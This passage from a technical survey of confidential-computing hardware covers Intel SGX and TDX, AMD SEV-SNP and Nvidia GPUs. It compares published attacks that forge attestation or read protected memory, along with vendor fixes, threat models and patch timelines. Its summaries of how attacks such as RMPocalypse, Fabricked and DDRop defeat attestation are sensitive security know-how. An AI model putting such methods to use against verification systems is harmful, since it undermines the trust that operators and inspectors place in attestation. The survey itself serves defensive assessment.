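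Responsibility was similarly divided for Heckler, an attack that got past login checks by sending false interrupts to protected machines. The fix went into Linux, the operating system inside the protected machine, rather than TDX.

As with SGX, leaving the defence to developers is more reasonable for a small program written by experts than for an ordinary server. Wilke considers it infeasible to rewrite everything that runs in a typical virtual machine in this careful style.

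None of these side-channel attacks forges an attestation report on its own. They matter to an inspector mainly when the software being checked handles keys or other secrets on the host's machine.

### Flaws in the TDX module

The most dangerous software flaws in TDX have been errors in Intel's own code. SGX relied mainly on hardware, microcode and a few small Intel enclaves. TDX adds the TDX module, Intel software in which a single mistake can remove all the protection.

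Customers can do little about such mistakes, as the worst flaw in Google's second review shows. Swidowski and colleagues consider a protected machine whose owner has switched debugging off and checked its attestation before giving it confidential data. If the machine moves to a server with a malicious host, that host could have the module import it with debugging on, which would give the host complete access to the machine's memory. The five-month review also turned up dozens of lesser bugs and possible improvements, according to SecurityWeek.

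Intel fixed the flaws in version 1.5.24 of the module for Sapphire Rapids and Emerald Rapids, and in version 2.0.14 for Granite Rapids. Six months later, in August, Intel (2026) disclosed three more vulnerabilities in the module, which affected all versions up to 1.5.28 and 2.0.16, including the ones that had fixed Google's findings. The most severe scored 7.0 and could expose or alter protected data.

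On the same day, Intel (2026) disclosed another flaw with the same score that affects only Xeon 6, the newest family. The processor mishandled overlapping protected memory ranges. A year earlier, Intel had repaired a different flaw involving overlapping memory on Granite Rapids, which is part of the same family.

OffSeq's *CVE-2026-44685* (2026) lists a November flaw with a score of 9.3 in the Migration Trust Domain, a small protected machine that manages the transfer of other protected machines between servers. An attacker could get past its authentication by impersonation.

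Nobody has publicly demonstrated an attack that uses the August or November flaws, so they do not count as breaks here. Intel's own employees found the August flaws, which is to Intel's credit.

Migration was involved in the worst flaw from Google's second review, the November flaw, and the attestation flaw that Microsoft and Intel found in 2024. An inspector has no obvious need for virtual machines that can move between servers, and could refuse to accept them. This would remove only some of the risk, because the 2024 flaw affected even machines whose owners had not made them movable.

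### Intel's repair list by generation

Intel's list of repairs allows a rough comparison of Ice Lake, the last server generation that supports only SGX, and the later generations that support TDX. The list has 24 entries, each covering one vulnerability or a group of related ones.

| Server family | Entries affecting it, February 2024 to February 2026 | Entries affecting it, May 2025 to February 2026 |
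|---|---|---|
| Ice Lake | 4 of 24 | 1 of 12 |
| Sapphire Rapids | 16 of 24 | 6 of 12 |
| Emerald Rapids | 11 of 24 | 6 of 12 |
| Xeon 6, Sierra Forest | 10 of 24 | 10 of 12 |
| Xeon 6, Granite Rapids | 6 of 24 | 6 of 12 |

From May 2025, when all five families were on the market, Sapphire Rapids, Emerald Rapids and Granite Rapids had six entries each and Sierra Forest had ten. Over the full period, the count falls from 16 for Sapphire Rapids to 11 for Emerald Rapids and six for Granite Rapids, but Xeon 6 went on sale during 2024, so Intel could fix earlier discoveries before shipping it.

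Four of the six flaws in Granite Rapids, the newest generation, also affect Sapphire Rapids, and the other two affect only Xeon 6 chips. Rocket Lake also had some flaws carried over from earlier chips and some new ones.

Eight of the 16 entries for Sapphire Rapids require a new TDX module, which Ice Lake does not have. Ice Lake had also been on sale for almost three years when the list began, so Intel had already dealt with many of its earlier problems. Its low figure therefore isn't evidence that Intel built it more carefully. Still, a chip with fewer features gives attackers fewer targets, and a verification system that needs only a small enclave would take on TDX's extra complexity without using most of it.

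Like counts of advisories, these totals are better evidence of how often operators have to patch than of how often someone could break in.

Ordinary design bugs are a separate check on whether processors are becoming more reliable. Chip makers list these bugs, called errata, in documents they keep updating after a processor goes on sale. *RemembERR* (Solt, Jattke and Razavi, 2022) collected 2,563 errata for Intel Core and AMD processors going back to 2008, and interprets the large number as a sign of significant gaps in testing before release. Most errata have nothing to do with TEEs, so they cannot show whether attestation has become safer. They also have the same bias as lists of attacks, because people have had longer to find bugs in older processors.

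## How AMD's generations compare

Each version of AMD's SEV blocked the main class of attack on the previous version, and researchers then found another class. Zen 5, AMD's newest generation with a track record, has at least as many known flaws as Zen 4. Most of its published flaws also exist in older chips, and Zen 5 appears in the most demonstrations partly because researchers had a Zen 5 machine they could modify.

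### From encrypted memory to an ownership table

The first version of SEV encrypted each virtual machine's memory with a separate key, so a hypervisor that read the memory got only ciphertext. But when a virtual machine handed control to the hypervisor, the processor saved the registers, which hold the values it is working on, to memory unencrypted. The hypervisor could read or change any of them.

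SEV-ES encrypted the saved registers, which ended that class of attack, but the hypervisor still controlled where each of a virtual machine's pages was in physical memory. *RMPocalypse* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2025) gives the example of a machine with a login check on one page and a function that always reports success on another. The hypervisor can't write anything meaningful to either page, but it can swap them, and the machine then lets anyone in. *SEVered* publicly demonstrated page remapping against SEV in 2018, the year before AMD launched SEV-ES, and many attacks of this type also worked on SEV-ES.

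SEV-SNP stopped this class of attack with the Reverse Map Table, which has a 16-byte entry for every 4 KB page of memory. The entry records which virtual machine owns the page and the address where that machine should see it. If the hypervisor swaps two pages, the addresses no longer match and the processor blocks the access. If the hypervisor assigns a different page to an address already in use, the hardware marks that page as not yet accepted. As Asad and colleagues explain, the virtual machine then gets an error when it tries to use the page and should shut down.

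After SEV-SNP was released, some researchers turned to watching how encrypted memory changes, and others to sending virtual machines false interrupts, as in Heckler and WeSee. The most damaging recent attacks misuse the chip's settings, many of which the hypervisor or the start-up firmware still controls.

In its response to the PowerHooK power-measurement attack, AMD says that the threat model of SEV-ES already excluded a fully malicious hypervisor. SEV-SNP is therefore the first version that can fairly be judged by whether it protects against one.

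### Ciphertext hiding

The ownership table stops the hypervisor from writing to a protected page, but not from reading its ciphertext. CipherLeaks worked because the hypervisor could tell from the ciphertext when a value changed and when an old value returned. Schlüter and colleagues cite two later attacks, HyperTheft and CipherSteal, that used the ciphertext to steal neural networks' weights and users' inputs.

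Ciphertext hiding stops the memory controller from returning a virtual machine's ciphertext to anyone but its owner. The feature is optional, but a customer can require it when launching a virtual machine. The attestation report shows whether it is on, so a remote verifier can insist on it.

Asad and colleagues list other options on recent AMD chips. One filters interrupts in hardware, and another stops the hypervisor from using the processor's performance counters to spy on a virtual machine. Most don't appear in the attestation report, so they are less useful to an inspector who doesn't trust the host.

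Ciphertext hiding does not protect against a memory interposer, as TEE.fail showed, or against an attacker who can get the chip to decrypt the data, as Mior did.

### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

On a server with 4 TB of memory, the ownership table takes up 16 GB, which is far too much to keep inside the processor. AMD therefore stores the table in ordinary memory and uses some of its entries to protect the pages that hold it. Those entries can't protect the table until it exists, so during start-up AMD's Secure Processor fills it in behind temporary barriers.

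RMPocalypse exploited a gap between the temporary barriers and the permanent protection. The barriers block writes at the memory controller, but the hypervisor could hold a write in the processor's cache until the barriers were removed. A single eight-byte write could compromise the whole table, according to the attack's website, *RMPocalypse* (2025).

Fabricked and Mior also interfered with start-up by misdirecting the Secure Processor's writes. In Fabricked, the writes never reached memory. According to The Hacker News, the Mior team believes the Secure Processor reads the written values back to check them, so the team redirected the writes to a graphics card, which could return those values. In both cases, start-up finished without errors even though all or part of the real table remained unwritten.

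BreakFAST exploits the Secure Processor's privileges. AMD's chips rank requests on eight levels of trust, with the Secure Processor at the highest and the hypervisor at the lowest. The hypervisor could map an on-chip device's registers to an address that the Secure Processor treated as ordinary memory, then request a write there. XCA reports that BreakFAST used this to disable the check that keeps plug-in devices out of protected memory.

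Staleus changes the data the Secure Processor reads without redirecting its requests. The hypervisor can change a setting that determines whether the Secure Processor checks the other cores' caches for newer data. When that check is off, the Secure Processor reads outdated data from memory, and old data in a cache can later overwrite what it has written.

StackWarp attacks a running virtual machine. Programs keep temporary values and return addresses in an area of memory called the stack, and a register points to the current position. CISPA found an undocumented setting that lets a hypervisor shift this pointer in a virtual machine running on the same core. The attack requires simultaneous multithreading, AMD's equivalent of Hyper-Threading. A customer can refuse to run with multithreading, and the attestation report records that choice, so a verifier can rule out the attack without waiting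 for a patch.

Skyfall reads data that the processor has left in its cache. The hypervisor deliberately makes a virtual machine fail to start. By then the processor has already loaded part of the machine's saved state, and it skips the usual clean-up. *SKYFALL* also describes recovering decrypted microcode updates and protected firmware memory. AMD does not publish its microcode in readable form, so the decrypted updates could help researchers find further flaws.

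| Attack | What the attacker must control | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| RMPocalypse (CVE-2025-0033) | Hypervisor | 99.9% chance of switching on debugging within 7.2 milliseconds; forged attestation |
| StackWarp (CVE-2025-29943) | Hypervisor, with multithreading on | Four complete attacks, including two that gained administrator-level control |
| Fabricked (CVE-2025-54510) | Hypervisor and start-up firmware | Debugging switched on in 1.6 milliseconds on average over 1,006 runs; forged attestation |
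| BreakFAST (CVE-2025-61971 and CVE-2025-61972) | Hypervisor and a device with direct memory access | Debugging switched on in all 100,000 runs, in 3.2 milliseconds on average; forged attestation |
| Staleus (CVE-2025-54509) | Hypervisor | Reads and writes a virtual machine's memory, with a 100% success rate |
| Mior | Hypervisor, start-up firmware and a plug-in device | Debugging switched on in all 1,000 runs with ciphertext hiding on; forged attestation |
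| Skyfall (CVE-2026-40671) | Hypervisor | Saved register values and a disk-encryption key |

In one of the StackWarp attacks, a single faulty signature was enough to recover a 2,048-bit private key, according to The Hacker News (2026).

None of the seven attacks requires opening the machine. Controlling the start-up firmware would be hard for an outside hacker, but not for a cloud company, which often designs its own motherboards, or for a state that owns the servers. AMD explicitly treats this firmware as untrusted, so Fabricked and Mior fall within SEV-SNP's threat model.

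### Whether the fixes generalise

AMD's design changes have protected against a wider range of attacks than its patches. Encrypting the registers ended a whole class of attack, and the ownership table ended page swapping by software. RMPocalypse, Fabricked and Mior had to corrupt the table because they could not bypass it while it worked. Patches have usually blocked only one route to a target, and researchers have soon found another.

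RMPocalypse, Fabricked, BreakFAST and Staleus all target the record that the Secure Processor keeps for each virtual machine. The record holds the machine's launch measurement and shows whether debugging is allowed. The Secure Processor encrypts the record but does not check whether anyone has altered the ciphertext. Anyone who can write to the record can therefore scramble the part that controls debugging, with an even chance that it comes out as "allowed". The chance of success within $n$ attempts is

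$$P(n) = 1 - 2^{-n}$$

The chance of success reaches 99.9% after ten attempts. The formula predicts an average of two attempts, close to the 1.97 that Fabricked needed and the 2.04 that BreakFAST needed. The virtual machine cannot detect the failed attempts. Attackers forge attestation through the same record by swapping in a harmless machine's measurement.

According to Schlüter and colleagues, Google had proposed this way of switching on debugging in a review of SEV-SNP, which Schlüter and Shinde date to 2022, three years before RMPocalypse. Mior achieved the same two results in 2026, so AMD's repairs up to then had not removed this weakness. An authentication code tied to each virtual machine would probably have blocked the simplest versions of all these attacks, but it would not have stopped everything, because RMPocalypse could also inject code directly into a virtual machine's memory.

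Fabricked and BreakFAST share a second weakness. The chip applied its routing rules for devices to the Secure Processor's requests, even when those requests were meant for memory. Schlüter and colleagues found that this was one of two causes of Fabricked. The other was that the Secure Processor did not check that the firmware had locked the routing settings. XCA lists the shared weakness among the causes of BreakFAST. Correcting it would probably have stopped both attacks, but the researchers can't tell whether AMD could do so with an update or would need a new generation of chips.

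XCA also suggests that the Secure Processor give up its special privileges when it acts on the hypervisor's behalf. This would protect against future attacks like BreakFAST, but it may require new hardware.

The experiments are not always a good test of earlier fixes. The Zen 5 tests of Fabricked and BreakFAST used the same SEV firmware and microcode versions as RMPocalypse, which were current in February 2025, so they cannot show whether AMD's fix for RMPocalypse would have blocked these attacks. That seems unlikely, since the attacks work differently. Mior provides stronger evidence, because it worked both with and without the fix for Fabricked.

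Skyfall describes the clearest case of an incomplete repair. The Transient Scheduler Attacks of July 2025 exploited the way the processor guesses where data is in its cache, using a short code computed from the data's address. Two addresses can have the same code, which lets an attacker reach someone else's data. Those attacks used codes computed from the addresses that programs use. Skyfall showed that the processor also computes codes from physical addresses, and that AMD's fixes had left gaps.

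StackWarp is related to CacheWarp, a 2023 attack on SEV-SNP from the same institute, but it is not evidence of a failed fix in the same sense. CacheWarp relied on a register that AMD had left unlocked, while StackWarp uses an undocumented setting in a different register. Staleus, Fabricked and BreakFAST also depend on settings that untrusted software can change. AMD has repaired these one at a time. A systematic search for all such settings would be a better defence. Outside researchers have begun one and found StackWarp that way.

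### Where AMD disagrees

AMD has accepted that most of the recent attacks exploit genuine flaws. XCA reports that AMD considered Staleus in scope, and AMD assigned CVE numbers and issued fixes for others. Its disagreements with researchers are mostly about severity and which products a flaw affects.

RMPocalypse has a severity score of 6.0 out of 10 and is officially described as a race condition, an error that depends on the timing of two operations, according to SecurityWeek's *RMPocalypse*. As with Fabricked, the score is modest for a flaw that lets a host forge attestation. AMD points out that PowerHooK needs the processor's power-reporting interface and that SEV-SNP has a supported configuration to address this. This answer is reasonable if the customer can confirm the configuration, but of little use if only the host can.

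AMD's lists of affected products also need careful reading, because "not affected" can mean that a chip lacks the protection the attack breaks. CISPA found the setting behind StackWarp in every generation from Zen 1 to Zen 5, but AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* lists the embedded EPYC 7002 series, which is Zen 2, as not affected. Both can be right, because Zen 2 chips don't support SEV-SNP.

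A more serious discrepancy emerged in November 2026. AMD had said that Zen 5 was not vulnerable to two of the Transient Scheduler Attacks. According to The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026), AMD now says that it is, though in a different way from earlier chips, and has disclosed a third flaw of the same type. AMD rates all three as difficult to exploit, but that may matter less for confidential virtual machines, because a malicious host controls when they run and can repeat an attempt many times.

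### Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5

The table below covers the software attacks on SEV-SNP published since October 2025. "Tested" means researchers carried out the attack on that generation. "Affected" means AMD or the researchers list the generation as vulnerable. "Suspected" means the researchers think it may be vulnerable. A dash means no test has been reported. The last row shows the flaws that Skyfall builds on, not Skyfall itself.

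| Attack | Zen 3 (2021) | Zen 4 (2022) | Zen 5 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMPocalypse | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| StackWarp | Affected | Affected | Tested |
| Fabricked | Affected | Affected | Tested |
| BreakFAST | – | Tested | Tested |
| MilanLaunchy with BadFuse | Tested | – | – |
| Staleus | – | Tested | Tested |
| Mior | Suspected | Suspected | Tested |
| Transient Scheduler Attacks | Affected | Affected | Affected, after AMD's correction |

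The Fabricked entries for Zen 3 and Zen 4 are based on AMD's decision to issue firmware updates for them, which Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* treats as a sign of wider exposure. The table doesn't list any generation as unaffected by an attack. Until November, it would have wrongly listed Zen 5 as unaffected by the attack in the last row.

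Excluding the last row, the table lists six tested attacks on Zen 5, three on Zen 4 and two on Zen 3. Including generations marked as affected or suspected brings the totals to six for Zen 5, six for Zen 4 and five for Zen 3, so the apparent difference comes almost entirely from which generations researchers tested. All three were on sale throughout the period, so the observation window was the same for each.

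The tests concentrated on Zen 5 for practical reasons. The ETH Zurich group lacked a suitable motherboard for testing Fabricked, and later Mior, on older chips. It chose not to try Fabricked on rented cloud servers, partly because a mistake could have disabled them permanently. RMPocalypse, Fabricked, BreakFAST, Staleus and Mior all used the same Zen 5 model, the 16-core EPYC 9135. Most of the evidence on Zen 5 therefore comes from one group and one model, though the flaws are in parts of the design that other models probably share.

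A similar bias affects comparisons with Intel. Schlüter and colleagues first considered how both companies' processors check the configuration of their internal networks, but gave up on Intel because its checks are proprietary and undocumented, whereas AMD had published some of its firmware code. AMD's openness has probably lengthened its list of known flaws. But one difference lies in the designs themselves. According to XCA, Staleus does not apply to Intel's TDX, which has no separate security processor at the root of its protection.

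Of the six attacks tested on Zen 5, five also affect Zen 4, and the sixth, Mior, may. None of them shows that Zen 5 introduced a new flaw. However, Zen 5 has been on sale for only about two years, and most of the recent work looked at parts it shares with Zen 4, so flaws in its new features could easily have gone unnoticed. The attacks do show that AMD did not remove the older weaknesses in the Secure Processor and the internal network when it designed Zen 5.

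Newer generations have some advantages. Zen 4 and Zen 5 automatically keep encrypted and unencrypted copies of data in the caches consistent, while Zen 3 leaves this to software, which made RMPocalypse harder to repair on Zen 3. Zen 5 also offers ciphertext hiding. For an inspector, the strongest reason to avoid Zen 3 is that MilanLaunchy with BadFuse extracted the secret used to derive Zen 3's attestation keys. An inspector choosing among the three should prefer Zen 5, with ciphertext hiding on and multithreading off. The inspector should not assume, however, that Zen 5's attestation is harder to forge than Zen 4's.

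## Physical attacks on memory, and the short record of GPUs

Current server processors are weaker than the first SGX chips against an attacker who can reach the memory modules. The first SGX chips checked that data read from memory was the latest version, a guarantee called freshness. Intel and AMD left this check out of server SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP to protect far more memory. Between December 2024 and September 2026, researchers published five physical attacks on the memory of these processors, each costing at most about $1,000. Nobody has published a comparable break of Nvidia's confidential GPUs, but those GPUs depend on the same processors.

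### The check that Intel and AMD left out

*A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors* (Gueron, 2016) explains why SGX had to detect old data put back in memory as well as altered data. Otherwise, an attacker could record the memory of a malicious enclave, let the processor load and measure a legitimate one, and then restore the recorded memory. The processor would run the malicious code while reporting the legitimate enclave's identity.

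The encryption engine in early SGX kept a counter for each 64-byte block of memory and raised it at every write. With $P$ for the data, $a$ for its address, $v$ for the counter and $E_K$ for encryption under the key $K$, the ciphertext was

$$C_{\text{early SGX}} = E_K(P, a, v)$$

Writing the same data to the same place twice therefore gave two different ciphertexts. The tree of authentication codes also protected these counters, so an attacker could not restore an old block together with its old counter. If any code failed to match, the engine discarded the data and locked the memory controller. The machine then had to restart with new keys, so a forger had only one attempt per restart.

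Later designs have no counter:

$$C_{\text{later designs}} = E_K(P, a)$$

*Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2021), a paper by four Intel engineers, gives the company's reasons for removing the tree. Each extra level multiplies the memory the tree can cover by eight, so going from the default 128 MB to the 1 TB of server SGX, a factor of about 8,200, would have needed five more levels. Fetching those levels would have used memory bandwidth, and programs that relied heavily on SGX memory were already slow. Without the tree, only a small delay for encryption remains.

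Intel replaced the tree with two less demanding defences against malicious software. Server SGX marks each block to show whether an enclave wrote it, and at start-up it checks that no two protected addresses lead to the same memory. A table by Johnson and colleagues shows that both early and server SGX keep data confidential, unaltered and fresh against software attacks. Against hardware attacks, early SGX still does all three, but server SGX offers only confidentiality. It does so only if the attacker sees each ciphertext once and cannot watch while the data changes. Intel had thus publicly described this weakness more than four years before the attacks of October 2025 exploited it.

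Early SGX also had physical weaknesses. Gueron says that its memory encryption engine was never meant to hide which addresses the processor uses. Lee, Jung and colleagues exploited this in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2020) by watching the memory bus to learn an enclave's access patterns. VoltPillager, a voltage attack, did not involve memory. Returning to early SGX is not an option. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a paper on protecting TEEs from physical attack, reports that Intel has discontinued it, partly because of its performance, and describes waiting for a robust hardware fix as unrealistic.

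### Five attacks in 21 months

| Attack | Public | Memory | Cost | Most serious results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | December 2024 | DDR4 and DDR5 | About $10 | Forged SEV-SNP attestation |
| WireTap | October 2025 | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Extracted an SGX attestation key |
| Battering RAM | October 2025 | DDR4 | Under $50 | Read and changed SGX memory; forged SEV-SNP attestation |
| TEE.fail | 28 October 2025 | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Forged SGX and TDX attestation; extracted keys from an SEV-SNP machine |
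| DDRop | September 2026 | DDR5 | $159 | Forged TDX attestation; also works against server SGX and SEV-SNP |

BadRAM uses a memory module that reports a false size, so that two addresses reach the same data. De Meulemeester and Wilke (2025) say in *BadRAM* that the attack takes one-time physical access to the module. Physical access may not always be necessary, since AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* also lists software routes for an attacker who controls BIOS updates or whose target has a non-compliant memory module. The Cloud Security Alliance lists both DDR4 and the newer DDR5 as affected. Server SGX and TDX already checked for such overlaps at start-up before AMD added its own check.

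WireTap and Battering RAM both use a memory interposer. Intel says that, among its own processors, both attacks were specific to the 3rd Gen Xeon. WireTap only observes memory traffic, but an attacker can use repeated ciphertexts to learn which one stands for which value. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that the researchers extracted an attestation key within 45 minutes. Keysight (2025) reports that Battering RAM gave the attacker free access to SGX memory and falsified attestation on SEV-SNP. The WireTap team told The Hacker News (2025) that their attack mainly exposes data while Battering RAM mainly alters it, but that the end result is the same.

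DDR5 runs faster than DDR4, and defenders of TEEs often argued that physical attacks needed a specialised laboratory. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier estimate of $170,000 for the equipment, but they carried out their attack for less than $1,000 with second-hand parts and basic soldering tools. They could monitor only one of the machine's memory channels, which was enough for the attack.

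On a fully patched 5th Gen Xeon with the attestation status "UpToDate", TEE.fail extracted the key that certifies the machine's attestation keys. SGX and TDX share this key, so the researchers could sign reports for either one without a TEE. The result was less severe on AMD's Zen 5, where TEE.fail extracted signing keys from a standard cryptographic library inside a confidential virtual machine but did not report forging AMD's attestation.

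Better protection for the attestation key would not have been enough on its own. Chuang and colleagues also attacked the Secret Network, the blockchain that an earlier team had broken using old SGX flaws. They took a node's private key directly from its enclave and used it to obtain the network's master key, without attacking attestation.

DDRop discards chosen writes to memory, so the processor keeps using old data as if it were new. DDR5's redesigned command system had made Battering RAM's method impractical, but this delayed active attacks by only 11 months. DDRop needs no slowdown that an operator might notice, and its device takes minutes to install. It is the first attack to break the integrity of a fully updated TDX machine, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

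De Meulemeester and colleagues used DDRop on TDX to give their own malicious virtual machine the launch measurement of a legitimate one, and the processor then signed a valid report for it. In a second attack, they switched on debugging for a victim's virtual machine, copied its memory and restored its original state. Each attempt at the second attack had a 50% chance of success, and the victim's attestation did not change.

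### Physical access and the vendors' threat models

Intel and AMD both say that these attacks are out of scope. Intel (2025) did not plan to assign a CVE number to WireTap or Battering RAM and pointed to the limits in its 2021 paper. It took the same position on TEE.fail. AMD refused to fix TEE.fail and, according to its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, also refused to fix the problem in a later report on duplicate memory addresses from several BadRAM researchers. But AMD had assigned BadRAM a CVE number and issued a fix. A list of CVE numbers would therefore include BadRAM and omit Battering RAM, which forged the same attestation after the fix.

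Many users of TEEs, however, don't trust whoever runs the building where the machine is kept. Chuang and colleagues point out that some blockchain networks accept any machine with valid attestation, wherever it is. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) explain in *Proof of Cloud* that an attestation report does not show whether the processor is in a guarded data centre or in the attacker's home. The DDRop team lists risks to machines in guarded buildings too: dishonest technicians, tampering during delivery, and access compelled by authorities.

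Excluding physical attacks changes the recent record considerably.

| Breaks from January 2024 to early December 2026 | All | Without physical attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Any product | 21 | 16 |
| SGX | 4 | 0 |
| TDX | 7 | 5 |
| SEV-SNP | 16 | 12 |
| Forged attestation on any product | 10 | 5 |
| Forged attestation on TDX | 2 | 0 |

Excluding physical attacks lowers the overall rate only from about seven a year to five and a half, but it removes half of the attestation forgeries. SGX would then appear to have had no breaks since 2023, and TDX attestation would appear never to have been forged, although the Microsoft and Intel review of 2024 found a software flaw that would have allowed it. The right-hand column, which excludes physical attacks, suits customers who trust the data centre, but an inspector whose opponent owns the machines needs the left-hand one.

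Even the full count is a poor guide to physical attacks, because it assumes that the vendor repairs each one. Intel has told researchers that a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption engine, so the weakness remains for as long as the processor is in use. Another interposer paper next year would add one to the count without making these machines much less secure. For anyone who can't rule out physical access, it is more useful to know that attackers can forge attestation on current TDX servers with a $159 device.

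### How Nvidia's GPUs depend on the processor

A GPU relies on a driver, which is software on the main processor that sends it work and manages its memory. Whoever controls the driver can interfere with the GPU's work. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (Wang and Oswald, 2024) explains that most designs for GPU TEEs therefore protect the driver inside a TEE on the main processor. For Nvidia, that TEE is the TDX or SEV-SNP virtual machine that the GPU requires.

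A remote user then checks two reports. The first, from the GPU, shows that a genuine Nvidia GPU is running in confidential mode, and the second, from the processor, shows that the virtual machine is protected and runs the expected software. The user relies on that software to make sure the GPU in the first report is the one doing the work.

TEE.fail broke this link by forging TDX attestation, which let the researchers present a GPU report from a different computer as their own. They did this with two applications, a tool for running code notebooks and a chat interface for a language model. CyberInsider reports that the attack could expose users' data from such tools, and that the researchers notified Intel, AMD and Nvidia between April and August 2025.

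The weak part in this attack was the Intel processor, so replacing a Hopper GPU with a Blackwell one would not have helped. The attack used no known flaw in the GPU, whose report was genuine but came from the wrong machine. The software attacks on SEV-SNP create a similar risk for GPUs attached to AMD processors, without requiring physical access.

The most significant published weakness in the GPU's own protection is still the exposed command metadata that Gu and colleagues found in Hopper. As of early December 2026, nobody had published an attack that read a customer's data from a confidential Nvidia GPU or forged the GPU's own report.

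### Strength or little testing

Hopper has gone three years without such a break. If breaks arrive at a constant rate $\lambda$ per year, the chance of none in three years is $e^{-3\lambda}$, which falls below 2.5% once $\lambda$ exceeds about 1.2. The 95% interval for Hopper is therefore zero to 1.2 breaks a year, lower than the estimate of about two a year for SGX, although SGX also had no serious break until it was about three years old.

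Researchers have probably tested Nvidia's GPUs less than CPUs. Nvidia's designs are largely closed, as Gu and colleagues found, and a data-centre GPU costs far more than the ordinary PCs on which researchers learned to attack SGX. Someone who wants to defeat the whole system can also attack the CPU instead, for which published attacks already exist.

Ordinary GPUs have a long list of known weaknesses. According to Wang and Oswald, GPUs have historically isolated programs from each other less strictly than CPUs do, which made it easier to recover data that a previous program left in memory. GPUs also expose performance measurements more openly, and their higher power use produces stronger physical signals. Confidential computing may fix some of these weaknesses, so they don't count as breaks of Hopper or Blackwell, but they make it likely that Nvidia's first attempts have serious flaws.

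Hopper has one advantage against interposers. Its memory is in the same package as the GPU chip, so there is no memory slot where an attacker could insert a device. De Meulemeester and Wilke list two principled defences, strong cryptography and closely integrated memory, though integrating memory limits how much a system can have and makes it harder to change. Hopper's packaging protects only data in the GPU's own memory, and the virtual machine that controls the GPU still uses ordinary memory modules.

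The absence of recorded attacks on Arm CCA is even less informative, because researchers have had almost nothing to attack. Claburn reported in The Register in December 2024 that CCA appeared from its specification to be protected from BadRAM, but that the researchers had no hardware to test. Rezabek and colleagues also knew of no commodity hardware with CCA when they wrote their paper. CCA may well share Intel's and AMD's weakness to interposers, since De Meulemeester and Wilke say that all three companies have abandoned strong memory cryptography.

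The absence of listed attacks is weak evidence of security for Hopper and no evidence for Blackwell or CCA. Blackwell has been usable in confidential mode for too short a time, and a CCA chip would need to be on sale to researchers for several years before its record could be compared with those of TDX or SEV-SNP.

### Guarding against physical access

One response is to establish where the machine is. Rezabek and colleagues built a system for TDX on Google Cloud that combines the processor's attestation with a second signature from a security chip certified by the cloud provider. A verifier can then check that both come from the same machine in the provider's data centre. Chuang and colleagues describe a stricter option, in which users accept only individual processors listed as being in secure places. Both approaches assume that whoever runs the building is honest. Rezabek and colleagues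 argue that a cloud company would lose more in reputation than it could gain from an attack, but this fails if the company or state that owns the building is the one suspected of cheating.

Another response is cryptographic integrity, an optional Intel mode that adds an authentication code to each block. Intel says it gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM and is available on 5th Gen Xeon and Granite Rapids. It should not stop TEE.fail, because repeated data can still produce repeated ciphertext. It helps only partly against DDRop. De Meulemeester and colleagues found that it stops an attacker from tampering with other people's virtual machines, but not from forging the measurement of the attacker's own. It therefore protects cloud customers more than it protects a remote verifier, whose main worry is an owner who runs one program and reports another.

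A full repair would restore freshness for large memories, which academic researchers have been working on. *SecScale* (2024) describes one experimental system, Penglai, that caches parts of the integrity tree to reduce overhead. AMD has promised defences against physical attacks in the EPYC 9006, but these are only now reaching the market.

On 12 November 2026 AMD also announced the Versal TR devices, which are designed to resist tampering and combine processor cores, AI engines and programmable logic on one chip. TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems* reproduces the announcement. A second chip with sensors is bonded over the back of the main one, where a well-equipped laboratory might try to reach its secrets. If someone removes or damages this cover, the device will not start. Versal TR is also better at detecting voltage glitches,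 including glitches on two power supplies at once. AMD says that customers who need this level of security today usually build their own enclosures.

These features address opening the chip and disturbing its voltage, two kinds of attack that the SEV-SNP threat model excludes. They would not have stopped any of the five memory attacks, which leave the processor intact and target its connection to memory. AMD's announcement describes no new protection for that connection. Versal TR is an embedded product for uses such as defence systems, industrial equipment and data-centre networking, and it does not protect existing EPYC servers or Nvidia GPUs. AMD expects to ship the first samples in the second half of 2027 and start production in the first half of 2028.

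## From disclosure to a repaired machine

A published flaw stays dangerous until verifiers reject the machines that still have it, and this has often taken months. Attacks that use a memory interposer have no fix on current processors. When a vendor can fix a flaw, the patch still has to reach each machine through several companies. For ÆPIC Leak, which exposed leftover enclave data on Intel's Ice Lake and Rocket Lake chips, enforcement began almost a year after the flaw was privately reported, and later still on the most popular machines.

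### ÆPIC Leak, stage by stage

A repair usually goes through seven stages, though the order of the middle ones can vary.

1. Researchers report the flaw to the vendor in private.
2. Both sides keep it secret under an embargo while the vendor prepares a fix.
3. The researchers and the vendor publish.
4. The vendor releases new microcode.
5. The company that makes the server or motherboard builds the microcode into an update for the BIOS, the machine's start-up firmware, and tests it on each product.
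6. The machine's owner installs the update.
7. Verifiers start rejecting machines that lack it.

The fifth stage exists because a processor loses its microcode updates when it restarts and has to load them again. An operating system can load them, but on older SGX machines it did so after the processor had derived its keys from the version number of the microcode that the BIOS loaded. A machine patched by the operating system therefore still attested as out of date.

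| Stage of the ÆPIC Leak repair | Date | Days since the private report |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers told Intel | 5 December 2021 | 0 |
| Publication | 9 August 2022 | 247 |
| Unpatched machines still passed attestation | 1 October 2022 | 300 |
| Microcode fix, according to the *SGX.Fail* survey | Last quarter of 2022 | 300 to 391 |
| Intel began rejecting some unpatched machines | 29 November 2022 | 359 |
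| Intel extended this to popular servers and desktops | January 2023 | 392 to 422 |
| Original date for the TCB recovery | 7 March 2023 | 457 |

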